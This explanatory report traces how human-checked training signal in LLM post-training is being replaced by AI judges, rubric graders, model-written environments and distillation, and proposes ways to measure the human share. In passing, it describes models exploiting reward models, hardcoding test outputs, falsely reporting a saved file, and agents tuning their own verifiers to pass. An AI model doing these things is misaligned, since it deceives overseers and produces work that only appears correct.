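# The shrinking share of human-verified signal in frontier AI training

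## What is human-verified signal, and where does it enter training?

A large language model assigns a probability to each word or word fragment (a token) that could come next in a text. Developers train it by adjusting billions of numerical parameters towards a target. The training signal is whatever sets that target. It can be text to imitate, a judgment that one answer is better than another, or a number such as 1 for a passed test and 0 for a failed one. Human-verified signal is the part whose correctness a person has checked, either by examining the item itself or by examining the grader that produced it. In the training recipes of 2022, people wrote or checked most of the signal that taught models how to behave. Other models, automated graders and simulated practice tasks now supply much of it. Developers use this signal to convey what they want from a model, so the change in its source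 could affect whether models do what people intend.

### The stages of training

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer runs the model over a very large amount of text, most of it from the web, and adjusts the parameters at every position to make the actual next token more probable. People wrote much of this text, but nobody has verified it as an answer to a question. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example of the result. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B continues with the right name, then calendar trivia and a passage on plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built by training Llama 3.1 further, gives the name and the dates of the presidency and stops.

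Everything after pretraining is post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with finished answers. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but the training loss counts only the answer's tokens. Preference tuning uses preference labels, which record which of two responses a judge found better. Each label carries at most one bit of information, whereas a demonstration specifies every token. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many responses, each response receives a score called a reward, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring responses more probable. The score may come from a reward model, which is trained on preference labels to score new responses, or from a mechanical check, in which case developers call the scores verifiable rewards.

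Some recent recipes add on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes a response and is trained to match a teacher model's probabilities at every token. Lambert counts nine specialist teachers for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4, two recent Chinese models. This step uses no human labels, though human labels may well have shaped the teachers.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback, step by step

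Human judgement has its most explicit role in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set out the standard recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, where they turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a family of instruction-following models.

OpenAI started with demonstrations. It hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and then fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate those answers.

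The contractors then switched to comparing model responses. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give the usual reason in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book: people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, and for qualities such as tone or harmlessness there is seldom a single right answer. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine responses. A ranking of four yields up to 6 pairs, and a ranking of nine up to 36.

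These pairs train the reward model, a language model whose output layer the researchers had replaced with one that emits a single number, *r*, for a prompt and a response. The link between the numbers and the labels is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, in which the probability that answer A beats answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

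Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters to make −log *P*, averaged over the choices people actually made, as small as possible.

Liu and colleagues use a real comparison from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback. Asked who the South African president is, the model Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The person preferred GPT-4's answer. Suppose, with made-up scores, that a half-trained reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 1.5 and the Zuma answer 0.3. The difference is 1.2, so *P* = 1/(1 + e^−1.2) = 0.77, and the loss is −log 0.77, about 0.26. If the scores were swapped, *P* would be 0.23 and the loss 1.46. The correction to the score difference would also be more than three times as strong, because it is proportional to 1 − *P*. Adding 10 to both scores would change nothing, because only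 the difference between them matters, so the scores rank the answers against each other but don't show whether either is good enough.

The label also doesn't record why the person chose that response. It correctly named Ramaphosa, but it was also longer than the other response and the only one with a caveat, and training can raise the score for any of these features. Ouyang and colleagues suspected a similar effect in their own results. They had told labellers to reward epistemic humility, and InstructGPT hedged on simple questions, such as what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin.

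The last step is optimisation. The model answers prompts from a further set of about 31,000, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the parameters to raise this quantity:

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here *x* is the prompt and *y* is the response. The two π terms are the probabilities that the model in training and the fine-tuned starting model assign to that response. The coefficient β, which was 0.02 for InstructGPT, sets the size of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If the model in training makes each token of a 100-token response 1.2 times as probable as the starting model does, the logarithm of the ratio is about 18 and the penalty is about 0.36, enough to cancel a modest gain in reward. Liu and colleagues warn that without the penalty, the model may drift too far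 and exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving.

No person labels anything in this last step, so the result depends heavily on the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward models predicted the preferences of contractors whose labels they had trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other contractors 69.6% of the time. Both figures are close to the 72.6% rate at which the contractors agreed with one another. The effect on behaviour was large. Labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters.

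### What makes a signal correct

Behind any label or score stands a person's judgement, a mechanical or physical check, or another model's judgement.

Whether a person's judgement is correct depends on who they are and what instructions they had. OpenAI told its contractors to prioritize helpfulness when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. The same response could win under one instruction and lose under the other. People also disagree when given the same instructions. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, cite an analysis by Zhang and colleagues which found that annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples in two public preference datasets, and that pure error accounted for under a quarter of those cases. Datasets with one annotator per item, or a single merged label, don't show this disagreement. A preferred answer may also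 be false because, as Lambert points out, every response on offer may be wrong.

A mechanical check compares an answer with a key, runs a program against tests or verifies a proof. A physical check reads an instrument, such as a meter that records how much energy a machine used. In Lambert's example of a mechanical check, a prompt asks for the sum of all primes below 20, and the reward is 1 if the model's final answer is 77. This check takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it doesn't test the reasoning, so a model that reaches 77 through bad reasoning still gets the full reward.

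Code can pass its tests without doing what the developer wanted. In another of Lambert's examples, the prompt asks for a function that returns the *n*th Fibonacci number, and the tests check that 0 gives 0, 1 gives 1, and 10 gives 55. His sample solution passes, but so would a program that stored those three numbers and returned 0 for everything else. Even the sample solution, which calls itself twice at each step, would need some 40 billion calls to compute the fiftieth number, so if the developer wanted a function that people could use, the tests don't check for that either. Lambert means this only as an illustration, and a real test suite would be longer, but a longer suite would narrow the gap without closing it. Running the tests establishes only that certain outputs match. Somebody has to read the tests with the developer's purpose in mind to judge whether matching outputs are enough.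 Once somebody has, a passing test counts as indirectly human-verified. If a model wrote the tests and no person looked at them, the reward is exact but not human-verified.

Another model's judgement may come from a reward model or from an LLM judge, a language model prompted or trained to score other outputs. Constitutional AI uses such a judge to compare answers against written principles, and rubric rewards use one to apply a list of criteria. Lambert's rule of thumb for preference data is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while model-made labels have low noise and high bias. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also warns that AI feedback may inherit the judge's biases. Random errors tend to cancel over many labels, while a judge's bias toward its own style of answer recurs in all of them. The rule somewhat overstates the noise in human labels, because according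 to figures from Xu and colleagues, much of what looks like noise is people legitimately wanting different things.

### Where people can enter a pipeline

Besides labelling, human judgement can enter training when people build environments, the simulated task settings in which a model practises by reinforcement learning. InstructGPT's environment was about as simple as one can be.

| Entry point | What people decide there | InstructGPT, 2022 |
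|---|---|---|
| Choosing prompts | Which requests the model practises on | Mostly requests from OpenAI's customers, at most 200 per user, plus some that labellers wrote |
| Writing principles and rubrics | What counts as a better answer | Researchers wrote the labelling instructions and revised them along the way |
| Labelling | Which particular answers are good | About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations and ranked responses |
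| Building environments | What the task is, which tools it offers, how a grader scores it | One prompt, one response, one score |
| Validating graders | Whether scores track what the developer wanted | Researchers tested reward models on labellers whose data they had held back |
| Accepting or rejecting the final model | Whether the result is good enough to use | Labellers rated outputs on prompts from customers outside the training data |

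Human input influences training much more at some of these points than at others. A single ranking determines the order of a few dozen pairs of responses at most, while a sentence in the labelling instructions can affect every ranking. Ouyang and colleagues describe their models as aligned to the contractors, to the researchers who wrote the instructions, and implicitly to the customers whose prompts went into the dataset. Many of those customers came from a waitlist that began with OpenAI employees. Some decisions that sound human were already partly automated. For example, the researchers chose the final version of their supervised model by its reward-model score.

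Human verification can also go out of date as models change. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, RLHF in production is rarely a single pass, and developers keep revising the preference data, evaluation prompts, safety policies and reward models. Lambert adds that preference labels work best on responses from the current family of models, because each model has its own patterns. So a reward model validated in the first round may, by the fourth, be scoring text quite unlike the text it was validated on.

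### Human-written, human-checked, human-derived

The phrase "human data" can refer to three kinds of signal, which need to be separated when measuring the human share. Signal is human-written if a person composed it, as with a web page or a contractor's demonstration. It is human-checked if a person has judged it right, whatever its origin. For example, a contractor who ranks a model's responses is checking text that the model wrote. Signal is human-derived if it comes from a system shaped by human judgements but nobody has looked at the particular item, as with the scores in the last step of RLHF.

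Human-verified signal is training signal that a person has checked, either directly or by testing the grader that scored it. Ordinary web text does not qualify, even if a person wrote it. Human-derived scores qualify only to the extent that someone has tested the grader. Scores from InstructGPT's reward model qualify indirectly, because the model was tested and agreed with a contractor roughly 70% of the time. A judge model trained on the labels of an earlier judge model, which learned from people, also produces human-derived scores, so the term does not specify how many models separate the person from the score.

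How large is the human-verified share of the signal that trains today's most capable models? How much does alignment, the effort to make models act as people intend, depend on it? And is there a minimum amount of human judgement below which alignment techniques fail? The share can be small even when alignment depends heavily on it. InstructGPT drew on human labels for fewer than 50,000 prompts, and post-training the full-size model took under 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3, yet those labels changed how the model behaved with almost every user. They were its human anchor, the judgements against which the rest of the pipeline is corrected. How small an anchor can be is an empirical question, and the answer depends on what else in the pipeline a person has checked.

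## How do AI feedback, automated graders and model-written environments replace human labels?

OpenAI's contractors wrote answers for InstructGPT to imitate and ranked the answers it produced. Models now do much of both jobs. The Chinese company Xiaomi began post-training MiMo-V2-Flash with supervised fine-tuning on millions of examples, and its own specialised models generated the responses, according to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026). Ranking is harder to hand over because OpenAI used the rankings to specify which behaviour it wanted. A developer that stops collecting rankings has to specify this through written principles, a rubric, a test or the behaviour of another model.

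### Written principles in place of labels

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known early method, *Constitutional AI*, in 2022. To train a model to avoid harmful answers without human labels for harmfulness, they wrote sixteen short principles and had a model apply them.

In the first stage, a model already trained with human feedback to be helpful answered prompts meant to provoke harmful replies. The researchers then gave the model a randomly drawn principle and asked it to criticise and rewrite its answer. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi. The model first recommends an app, but its rewritten answer calls the plan an invasion of privacy and advises against it. After several rounds of criticism and rewriting for each prompt, Anthropic fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers.

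The second stage replaced the rankings. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a judge model used a principle to choose between them. The judge's probabilities became the labels, so an 80% preference for answer A gave a label of 0.8 instead of 1. A reward model learned from these labels, and reinforcement learning then proceeded much as it had for InstructGPT. People wrote the principles and many of the prompts. They also supplied the helpfulness labels, which went into the same reward model, so AI feedback replaced only part of the human signal.

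Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 is much longer and mostly gives reasons instead of listing rules. Anthropic says its Claude models use it to generate training data, including conversations in which the constitution matters, answers that fit it, and rankings of alternative answers, so the same document guides both demonstrations and preference labels.

OpenAI described a related method, deliberative alignment, in December 2024. A model receives a request together with the relevant safety policy, reasons about how the policy applies, and answers. A judge model that also has the policy scores the results. OpenAI discards the weak ones, deletes the policy from the prompts, and fine-tunes on the rest, so the model has to recall the policy without seeing it. During reinforcement learning, the judge scores new answers against the policy again. People wrote the policy, but according to OpenAI,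 nobody had to write example answers.

With either company's method, a person has checked the principle but not each application of it. A judge model can use one instruction to choose the less harmful answer in a hundred thousand comparisons, and each label depends on how the model interprets "harmful". The labels are only human-derived unless someone compares a sample of them with human judgements.

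Developers can reduce an AI judge's random errors, though not its biases, by asking it several times and taking a vote. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this for open-ended questions, using DeepSeek-V3 as its own judge. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) shows that six votes raised the model's average on RewardBench, a test set of comparisons with known better answers, from 87.0% to 89.6%, and its score on difficult chat comparisons from 79.8% to 82.6%.

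### Graders that read and graders that compute

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) defines an LLM judge as a function that takes the item under evaluation and some context, and returns a verdict. The verdict can be a preference between two responses or a grade for one. People can still contribute through the context, which can include a rubric, a reference answer or worked examples.

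Under this definition, an ordinary judge has only the information in that package, so it can miss errors that the package doesn't show. For example, if an AI agent reports that it has corrected and saved a spreadsheet, the transcript may look complete even if the file on disk hasn't changed. You et al. survey a newer kind of judge, the agentic judge, which can open the file, rerun the code or look up a source before it decides. They compared five agentic judges on three benchmarks and found uneven gains.

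Reward models have also changed since InstructGPT's, which output one number without reasons. *VerifyBench* (2025) traces the development from that design to generative reward models such as DeepSeek-GRM and ThinkPRM, which write out their reasoning before they score. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) goes further with STEP-GRM, a judge that must propose its own rubric for each pair of responses before it gives a verdict. During training, a copy of the model acts as the teacher and sees expert-supplied criteria for each instruction, along with which response each criterion favours. The judge learns to reach the teacher's conclusions without seeing the criteria. After training, it writes rubrics for instructions that no expert has looked at.

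Other models can even take over checking rubrics. In *Rationale Matters* (2026), a reward model for images and text writes rubrics, and separate "proxy" models test whether an independent evaluator can use them. This tests whether a rubric is clear and transferable, but a rubric that passes can still reward the wrong thing. People seem to remain more involved for coding agents, where *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes designing good rubrics as still largely manual.

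With verifiable rewards, a program does the scoring, but people still have to supply the answer key and decide what counts as a match. If the key holds 77 and a model writes "seventy-seven", a simple text comparison marks a right answer wrong. According to *VerifyBench*, rule-based checks usually depend on extensive hand-written rules and still often fail, so developers have begun to use a model to judge whether an answer matches the reference. Xiaomi combines programs with an LLM judge in this way for MiMo-V2-Flash's maths, coding and logic problems. For helpfulness and safety, it uses an LLM judge with detailed rubrics and reference answers.

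### One response, scored on a weighted rubric

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, explains rubric rewards with the example of a developer that wants its model to make better slide decks. The developer buys a working copy of PowerPoint from a data vendor, along with a rubric that the vendor may have hired consultants or designers to write. The made-up rubric below is for a deck summarizing a company's quarterly sales. In this example, a consultant wrote the criteria and set the weights, and an LLM judge decided whether one deck met each criterion.

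| Consultant's criterion | Weight | LLM judge's verdict | Consultant's own verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every figure matches the sales spreadsheet | 5 | Met | Not met |
| Each slide's title states its conclusion | 3 | Met | Met |
| No text runs off a slide | 2 | Not met | Not met |
| Score | 10 | 8/10 = 0.8 | 3/10 = 0.3 |

The judge saw pictures of the slides but never opened the spreadsheet, and a wrong sales figure looks just like a right one.

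The harm from the judge's mistake depends on how the other decks score. DeepSeek and several other developers train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model produces several responses to the same prompt. Training makes a response more probable if its reward is above the group's average and less probable if it is below. The difference is called the response's advantage. If three other decks score 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, the judge's score of 0.8 puts this deck 0.3 above the group average of 0.5, and training reinforces it, including its wrong figure. With the consultant's score of 0.3, the average would fall to 0.375, the deck would be 0.075 below it, and training would instead discourage it.

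A normal training run doesn't include the table's last column. The consultant checked the criteria, but the judge's scores go straight to the training algorithm. ChinaTalk reports that vendors also hire experts to grade sample decks. A developer could compare the judge's scores with those grades.

### An environment pipeline from start to finish

A rubric replaces the person who scores an answer. A model-written environment also replaces the people who devise the task and build its setting. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes one such pipeline in unusual detail, using a travel-planning task as its example.

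The process starts with a task category, such as planning a travel itinerary, and an AI agent in a sandbox (a sealed-off computer with a command line and a search tool). The agent finds or generates relevant data, stores it in a database, and then writes a set of tools for that database. The travel example has fifteen tools, including functions that list all the hotels in a city, look up the weather on a date, and submit the final plan.

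Next, the agent writes a simple task and two short Python programs: a solution, and a verifier that checks whether a proposed answer meets the task's conditions. The solution may call the tools and do logical calculations, but it may not read the database directly, so any task it solves can be solved with the tools alone. If the verifier rejects the solution, the agent edits either program until the solution passes. It then makes the task harder, updates both programs, and adds tools if the existing ones aren't enough.

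In DeepSeek's published example, the task is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating any city, hotel, restaurant or attraction. The second day's conditions depend on the price of the hotel, with looser conditions for cheaper hotels. If the hotel costs 800 yuan or more, the two restaurant meals must together cost less than 350 yuan, both restaurants must be rated at least 4.0, and the afternoon's ticket must cost less than 120 yuan. Finding a plan that meets all the conditions takes a long search, but checking one takes only a few comparisons. The pipeline is meant to produce tasks of this kind.

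In the last step, DeepSeek ran reinforcement learning on the tasks and kept only those that the model solved at least once in 100 attempts. That left 1,827 environments with 4,417 tasks.

DeepSeek's researchers designed this workflow, its restrictions and its filter, and other people wrote much of the web material the agent could use. But DeepSeek describes no step at which a person reads a task or a verifier. Agreement between the two programs is a weak substitute for that review, because the same agent wrote both and may change either one to make them agree. For example, the Hangzhou task has one rule for hotels at 500 to 800 yuan and another for hotels at 200 to 500, so a room at exactly 500 falls under both and a room at 150 falls under neither. Any verifier has to treat those cases somehow, and whatever the agent decided became the right answer. The filter removes impossible tasks and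 verifiers that reject everything, but it doesn't catch a verifier that accepts too much, because that makes a task easier to pass.

There is still decent evidence that the tasks are useful. On a sample of 50, the model that wrote them solved only 12% at the first attempt, and OpenAI's GPT-5-Thinking solved 62%. A model can write tasks that it usually fails because it makes them harder gradually and already has a working solution at each step. When DeepSeek trained a model by reinforcement learning on these tasks alone, it improved on three tool-use benchmarks outside the pipeline, whereas training only on coding and search tasks did not improve those scores. The verifiers must therefore have been right often enough for the model to learn something general. It is not known how many of the 4,417 tasks are faulty.

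These wholly synthetic tasks made up about 5% of the roughly 85,000 agent tasks that DeepSeek-V3.2 was trained on. The 24,667 coding tasks relied much more on human work. DeepSeek collected millions of bug reports from the code-hosting site GitHub, each paired with the code change that addressed it. An agent rebuilt the software, and DeepSeek kept an environment only if the recorded fix made at least one failing test pass and broke no passing tests. The reward therefore depends on reports, fixes and tests that software developers wrote for their own purposes.

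The largest group, 50,275 search tasks, depends much more on models. One agent explored an obscure subject on the web and wrote a question with an answer. Several other agents then tried to answer the question. A verification agent searched the web to check the answers, and the pipeline kept a question only if this agent found the first agent's answer correct and all the others wrong. DeepSeek calls the first agent's answer the ground truth, although only models have checked it.

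In *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), the Tongyi DeepResearch Team at Alibaba describes the data pipeline for its search agent as fully automatic, with no costly human annotation. That may well be accurate, but even without annotation, a question that an agent builds from web pages depends on what people wrote there, whether or not anyone has checked it.

### Models that set their own problems

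In self-play, a model learns from challenges it creates for itself. The idea comes from game-playing programs that improved by playing against copies of themselves. One copy of a language model can write problems while another tries to solve them, and both can learn from the result.

GRPO compares the reward for each attempt at a problem with the average for the group of attempts. If a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, a solver that passes a fraction *p* of its attempts has an average reward of *p*, so each success has an advantage of 1 − *p* and each failure an advantage of −*p*. When the solver always passes or always fails, every advantage is zero and it learns nothing. A good problem-setter therefore has to make problems harder as the solver improves.

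*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a production system that comes close to this. DeepSeek treats a task as a problem, an environment and a verification system, and trains the model to construct better tasks by rewarding it for their difficulty and correctness. Difficulty is fairly easy to measure by letting agents try the task. Correctness, meaning that the three parts fit together without a critical flaw, is harder to measure. Another model makes much of that judgment, whereas in Go the rules determine who has won.

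In DeepSeek's pipeline for coding tasks, AI agents create and check the tasks. One agent decides whether a software project can run in a container and whether a program can check the work, then picks a starting point and drafts the evaluation points. A second agent builds the environment and removes traces that would give away the solution. Several other agents then attempt the task. Another agent reads their attempts and looks for factual errors, mismatches between the task and its tests, and ways to cheat. If the task fails this inspection, a repair agent fixes it and sends it through the process again. DeepSeek also re-examines old tasks whenever a new training run produces new attempts at them.

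DeepSeek's employees and outside partners volunteer records of their work with the model, and employees report its failures, which the pipeline turns into new practice environments. This feedback comes from people who know what they were trying to do, and it continues for as long as they keep reporting. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes a vision with less human involvement, in which people only start the process and the model then generates data, selects it and evaluates the results without continuing human supervision. DeepSeek says that the model's ability to construct tasks is far from perfect. Yet it left its training algorithms unchanged and credits essentially all of its post-training gains to improvements in synthetic data and environments.

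### Environments that experts help to build

Vendors sell environments that involve more human work. In ChinaTalk's slide-deck example, the vendor builds a copy of PowerPoint and has experts from its network write the rubric and stress-test the copy. For coding, vendors may spend large sums on companies' private code, including the bugs and engineers' fixes. Early versions of these environments can still have faults, and ChinaTalk mentions rubrics that reward the wrong behaviour. But unlike in the Hangzhou task, someone who knows what a good slide deck looks like has had a chance to notice such faults.

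An hour of an expert's work on a rubric also helps grade every attempt at its task, perhaps thousands of them, so any mistakes in the rubric can affect all of those grades.

Some developers try to get even more training tasks from limited expert time. In *Micius-Flash* (2026), a report on a model for engineering work, semiconductor industry experts reviewed a seed set of real work scenarios, and an automated pipeline turned these into interactive environments and multi-step tasks. The experts' review did not cover each task the pipeline produced.

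This kind of human input may not last. ChinaTalk argues that a vendor's environment loses value as models improve, and that eventually a developer might as well have OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra build a slide-making environment.

### Many teachers, one student

With the substitutes described so far, the model learns directly from a reward or a label. Multi-teacher on-policy distillation, which spread among developers in 2026, puts teacher models between that signal and the final model. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, trace the method to MiMo-V2-Flash. They report that when a developer mixes maths, coding and agent tasks in one reinforcement learning run, improving the model in one area eventually makes it worse in another. Training specialist teachers for each area avoids this conflict, and separate teams can train them at the same time.

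Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, set out the procedure. The developer first fine-tunes a general model. From that starting point it trains a specialist for each domain by reinforcement learning, with whatever grader suits the domain, and then freezes the specialists. The general model becomes the student. It writes a response to, say, a maths problem, and the maths specialist reads the response and computes how probable it would have found each token. In the simplest version, the training signal for the token *y*<sub>t</sub> is

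$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t)$$

where each π is the probability that the model assigns to the token, given everything before it. Suppose the student gave a token a probability of 0.5. If the teacher gives it 0.8, the signal is log 1.6, or about +0.47, and training makes the token more probable. If the teacher gives it 0.1, the signal is about −1.61, and training makes it less so. A response of 1,000 tokens yields 1,000 such corrections, where ordinary reinforcement learning would give one score for the whole response.

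This made the student learn fast. Ma and colleagues tested the method on a 30-billion-parameter model in maths, instruction following and software engineering, using a scale where 0 was the student's starting point and 1 was the level of its specialist teachers. The student reached 0.94, compared with 0.88 for a model trained by reinforcement learning on all three domains at once. The student matched its teachers after about 25,000 examples in instruction following and 30,000 in software engineering, while the other model needed at least 150,000 in each domain to come close. Those counts cover only the distillation, not the teachers' earlier training.

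The important change for human labels is what the student model learns from. InstructGPT learned from a reward model, which learned from people. In the new recipe, the student learns from a teacher that learned from a grader, which a person may have written or tested. This chain is probably longest for qualities such as helpfulness and safety. In Xiaomi's recipe, an LLM judge scores the safety specialist against a rubric, the specialist learns from those scores, and the student copies the specialist. The student's signal is human-derived at every token, but to verify it, a person would have to examine the specialist or the judge behind it.

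Developers can still grade the student during distillation. By default, Xiaomi adds a second term to the formula, a reward for the outcome of the whole response, so a wrong answer can count against the student even where the teacher would have written the same thing. *Motif 3* (2026), by contrast, describes distilling from seven specialists with environment grading switched off, so the student was trained only to match what the relevant specialist would have written. If a specialist had learned to satisfy a faulty test, this step would not correct the habit.

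How closely the student copies its teachers may also matter. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), DeepSeek-V4's training compared the student's and teachers' probabilities across the entire vocabulary, not just for the token the student wrote. These probabilities reflect how a teacher writes, including traits that graders miss because their designers didn't think to measure them.

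Lambert and Timbers list Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and MAI-Thinking-1 among the 2026 models whose published recipes don't use this pattern. Developers who do use it can repeat it. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra went through two rounds, the second with refreshed teachers, and Xiaomi proposes a cycle in which students return to specialised training and become the next teachers. Each cycle would add another model between the newest student and the last human-written label.

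## How could the human share be measured?

When a student model copies a teacher that learned from an LLM judge, the human share of the student's training depends on what one counts. In an invented pipeline, contractors compare 10,000 pairs of responses. The developer tests an LLM judge against 1,000 of those comparisons, and the judge then labels another 1,000,000 pairs. A grader model learns from the judge's labels and marks 10,000,000 attempts as pass or fail during reinforcement learning. The prices below are estimates from *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), which compares what a fixed budget buys in human and AI labels.

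| Source of signal | Items | Price per item | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons | 10,000 | $1.30 | $13,000 |
| AI comparisons | 1,000,000 | $0.0102 | $10,200 |
| Automatically graded attempts | 10,000,000 | Not priced | Not priced |

### Labels and reward events

The simplest measure divides the number of human labels by the number of all labels:

$$\text{share of labels} = \frac{N_{\text{human}}}{N_{\text{human}}+N_{\text{AI}}} = \frac{10{,}000}{1{,}010{,}000} \approx 1\%$$

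This number depends on the unit counted. The 10,000 comparisons could be 10,000 separate decisions or come from 278 rankings of nine responses each, since each ranking yields 36 pairs. A single share also averages over different kinds of work. A developer's human share could be 1% overall but 40% in medicine. Lambert observes that synthetic data has replaced human data unevenly, and that people remain essential at the limit of models' abilities and for establishing ground truth.

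Counting labels also leaves out reinforcement learning, where most of the scoring happens. A broader measure adds the graded attempts to the denominator:

$$\text{share of scoring events} = \frac{N_{\text{human}}}{N_{\text{human}}+N_{\text{AI}}+N_{\text{graded}}} = \frac{10{,}000}{11{,}010{,}000} \approx 0.09\%$$

If only the rewards during reinforcement learning count, the human share is zero, as it was for InstructGPT.

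Under GRPO, the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt passes or every attempt fails. If such groups contain 60% of all attempts, counting only the other 4,000,000 raises the human share to 0.2%, even though nobody has labelled anything more. Neither way of counting measures how much influence a label has, so the 1,000 comparisons used to decide whether the judge was good enough count the same as any other 1,000.

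### Money

The share of spending weights each item by its price, *c*:

$$\text{share of spending} = \frac{c_{\text{human}}N_{\text{human}}}{c_{\text{human}}N_{\text{human}}+c_{\text{AI}}N_{\text{AI}}} = \frac{\$13{,}000}{\$23{,}200} \approx 56\%$$

The same people doing the same work now supply more than half of the total, because a human comparison costs about 127 times as much as an AI one. Banerjee and colleagues give a formula for moving between the two views. If a developer spends a fraction α of its labelling budget on people, then

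$$\frac{N_{\text{human}}}{N_{\text{AI}}} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{c_{\text{AI}}}{c_{\text{human}}}$$

Even with 90% of the budget going to people, the developer gets about 14 AI labels for every human one.

The human share of spending changes for reasons unrelated to human judgement. Nearly all of the $0.0102 per AI label pays for asking the judge about each pair 32 times and taking a vote. With one vote per pair, the million AI labels would cost roughly $460, and the human share would rise to about 97%. The share also depends on which costs are counted. The 56% leaves out the cost of grading attempts, which at a tenth of a cent each would add $10,000 and lower the human share to 39%. The $1.30 is a rough figure for crowdworkers' pay and excludes the salaries of the people who wrote their instructions.

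### Information

Another approach asks how much each event could tell the model. If one response wins a comparison with probability *p*, the label carries

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits on average. That is at most one bit, when either response is equally likely to win. In the earlier example about South Africa's president, the half-trained reward model gave the better answer a 77% chance, so on that model's estimate the label would carry about 0.78 bits. At 99%, it would carry 0.08.

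The same ceiling holds for a pass/fail reward, and Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) explains why. In policy-gradient methods such as GRPO, each update multiplies a direction by an advantage. The model's own attempt determines the direction, and only the advantage depends on what the developer rewards. A single pass/fail result, even for a long attempt, can therefore reveal at most one bit about what the developer rewards. The paper adds that other kinds of reinforcement learning might extract more. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, a 2025 essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, points out that a result provides the full bit only when the model succeeds half the time.

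If every event in the invented pipeline carries the maximum of one bit, the human share is again 0.09%. The share rises to about 0.26% if 95% of the graded attempts pass, because each attempt then carries only 0.29 bits.

The human share is much larger if it includes text that people wrote. Thinking Machines puts the information in typical training text at around one bit per token, so a demonstration of 300 tokens might supply as much information as 300 comparisons. Pretraining on ten trillion tokens, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's rough figure for GPT-4, would supply about a million times as many bits as the ten million graded attempts could at most. People wrote most of that text. So for the same model, a developer can report a human share of well over 99% if it counts human-written text, or less than 1% if it counts only labels people gave directly.

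Bits also don't measure relevance. The essay's example is the exact wording of a hastily written comment on a discussion board, which contains plenty of information that hardly anyone needs. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) starts from the opposite puzzle. Reinforcement learning delivers so few bits that its success is hard to explain, yet it does succeed, so a few well-placed bits can evidently have a large effect.

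It also matters which responses people compare. In the standard statistical model of preferences, according to Liu and colleagues, a comparison gives a reward model the most information when the two responses have very different features and the result is uncertain. The information is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the first response is preferred. For equally different responses, one evenly matched comparison therefore provides about as much information as 25 comparisons in which one response has a 99% chance of being preferred.

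Real labels also contain errors. If a label on a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers is right 80% of the time, it carries only 0.28 bits about the right answer. AI labels repeat the same errors, so adding up their bits overstates the total. Statisticians would instead estimate an effective sample size.

Dividing information into human and AI parts raises a deeper difficulty. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) models feedback as a chain in which people's values shape an internal judgement, which shapes the label they give. Each step can lose information about the values, and no later step can restore it. By the same theorem, if a judge's only information about the contractors' wishes came from their 10,000 comparisons, its million labels could contain at most 10,000 bits about those wishes, and all of that information would be human. But an LLM judge is also trained on a great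 deal of human writing, which may supply information about what people want that the contractors didn't. Nobody has a way to separate these two sources in a real judge.

### Distance from the last human check

None of these shares records whether anyone checked the graders. A distance does. Give a training item *x* a distance of 0 if a person judged it directly. If a grader *g* scored it, the distance is

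$$d(x) = 1 + d(g)$$

where *d*(*g*) is 0 if someone has compared the grader's scores with human judgements, and otherwise the distance of the labels that the grader learned from. If the trail never reaches a person, the item has no finite distance and belongs in a separate count.

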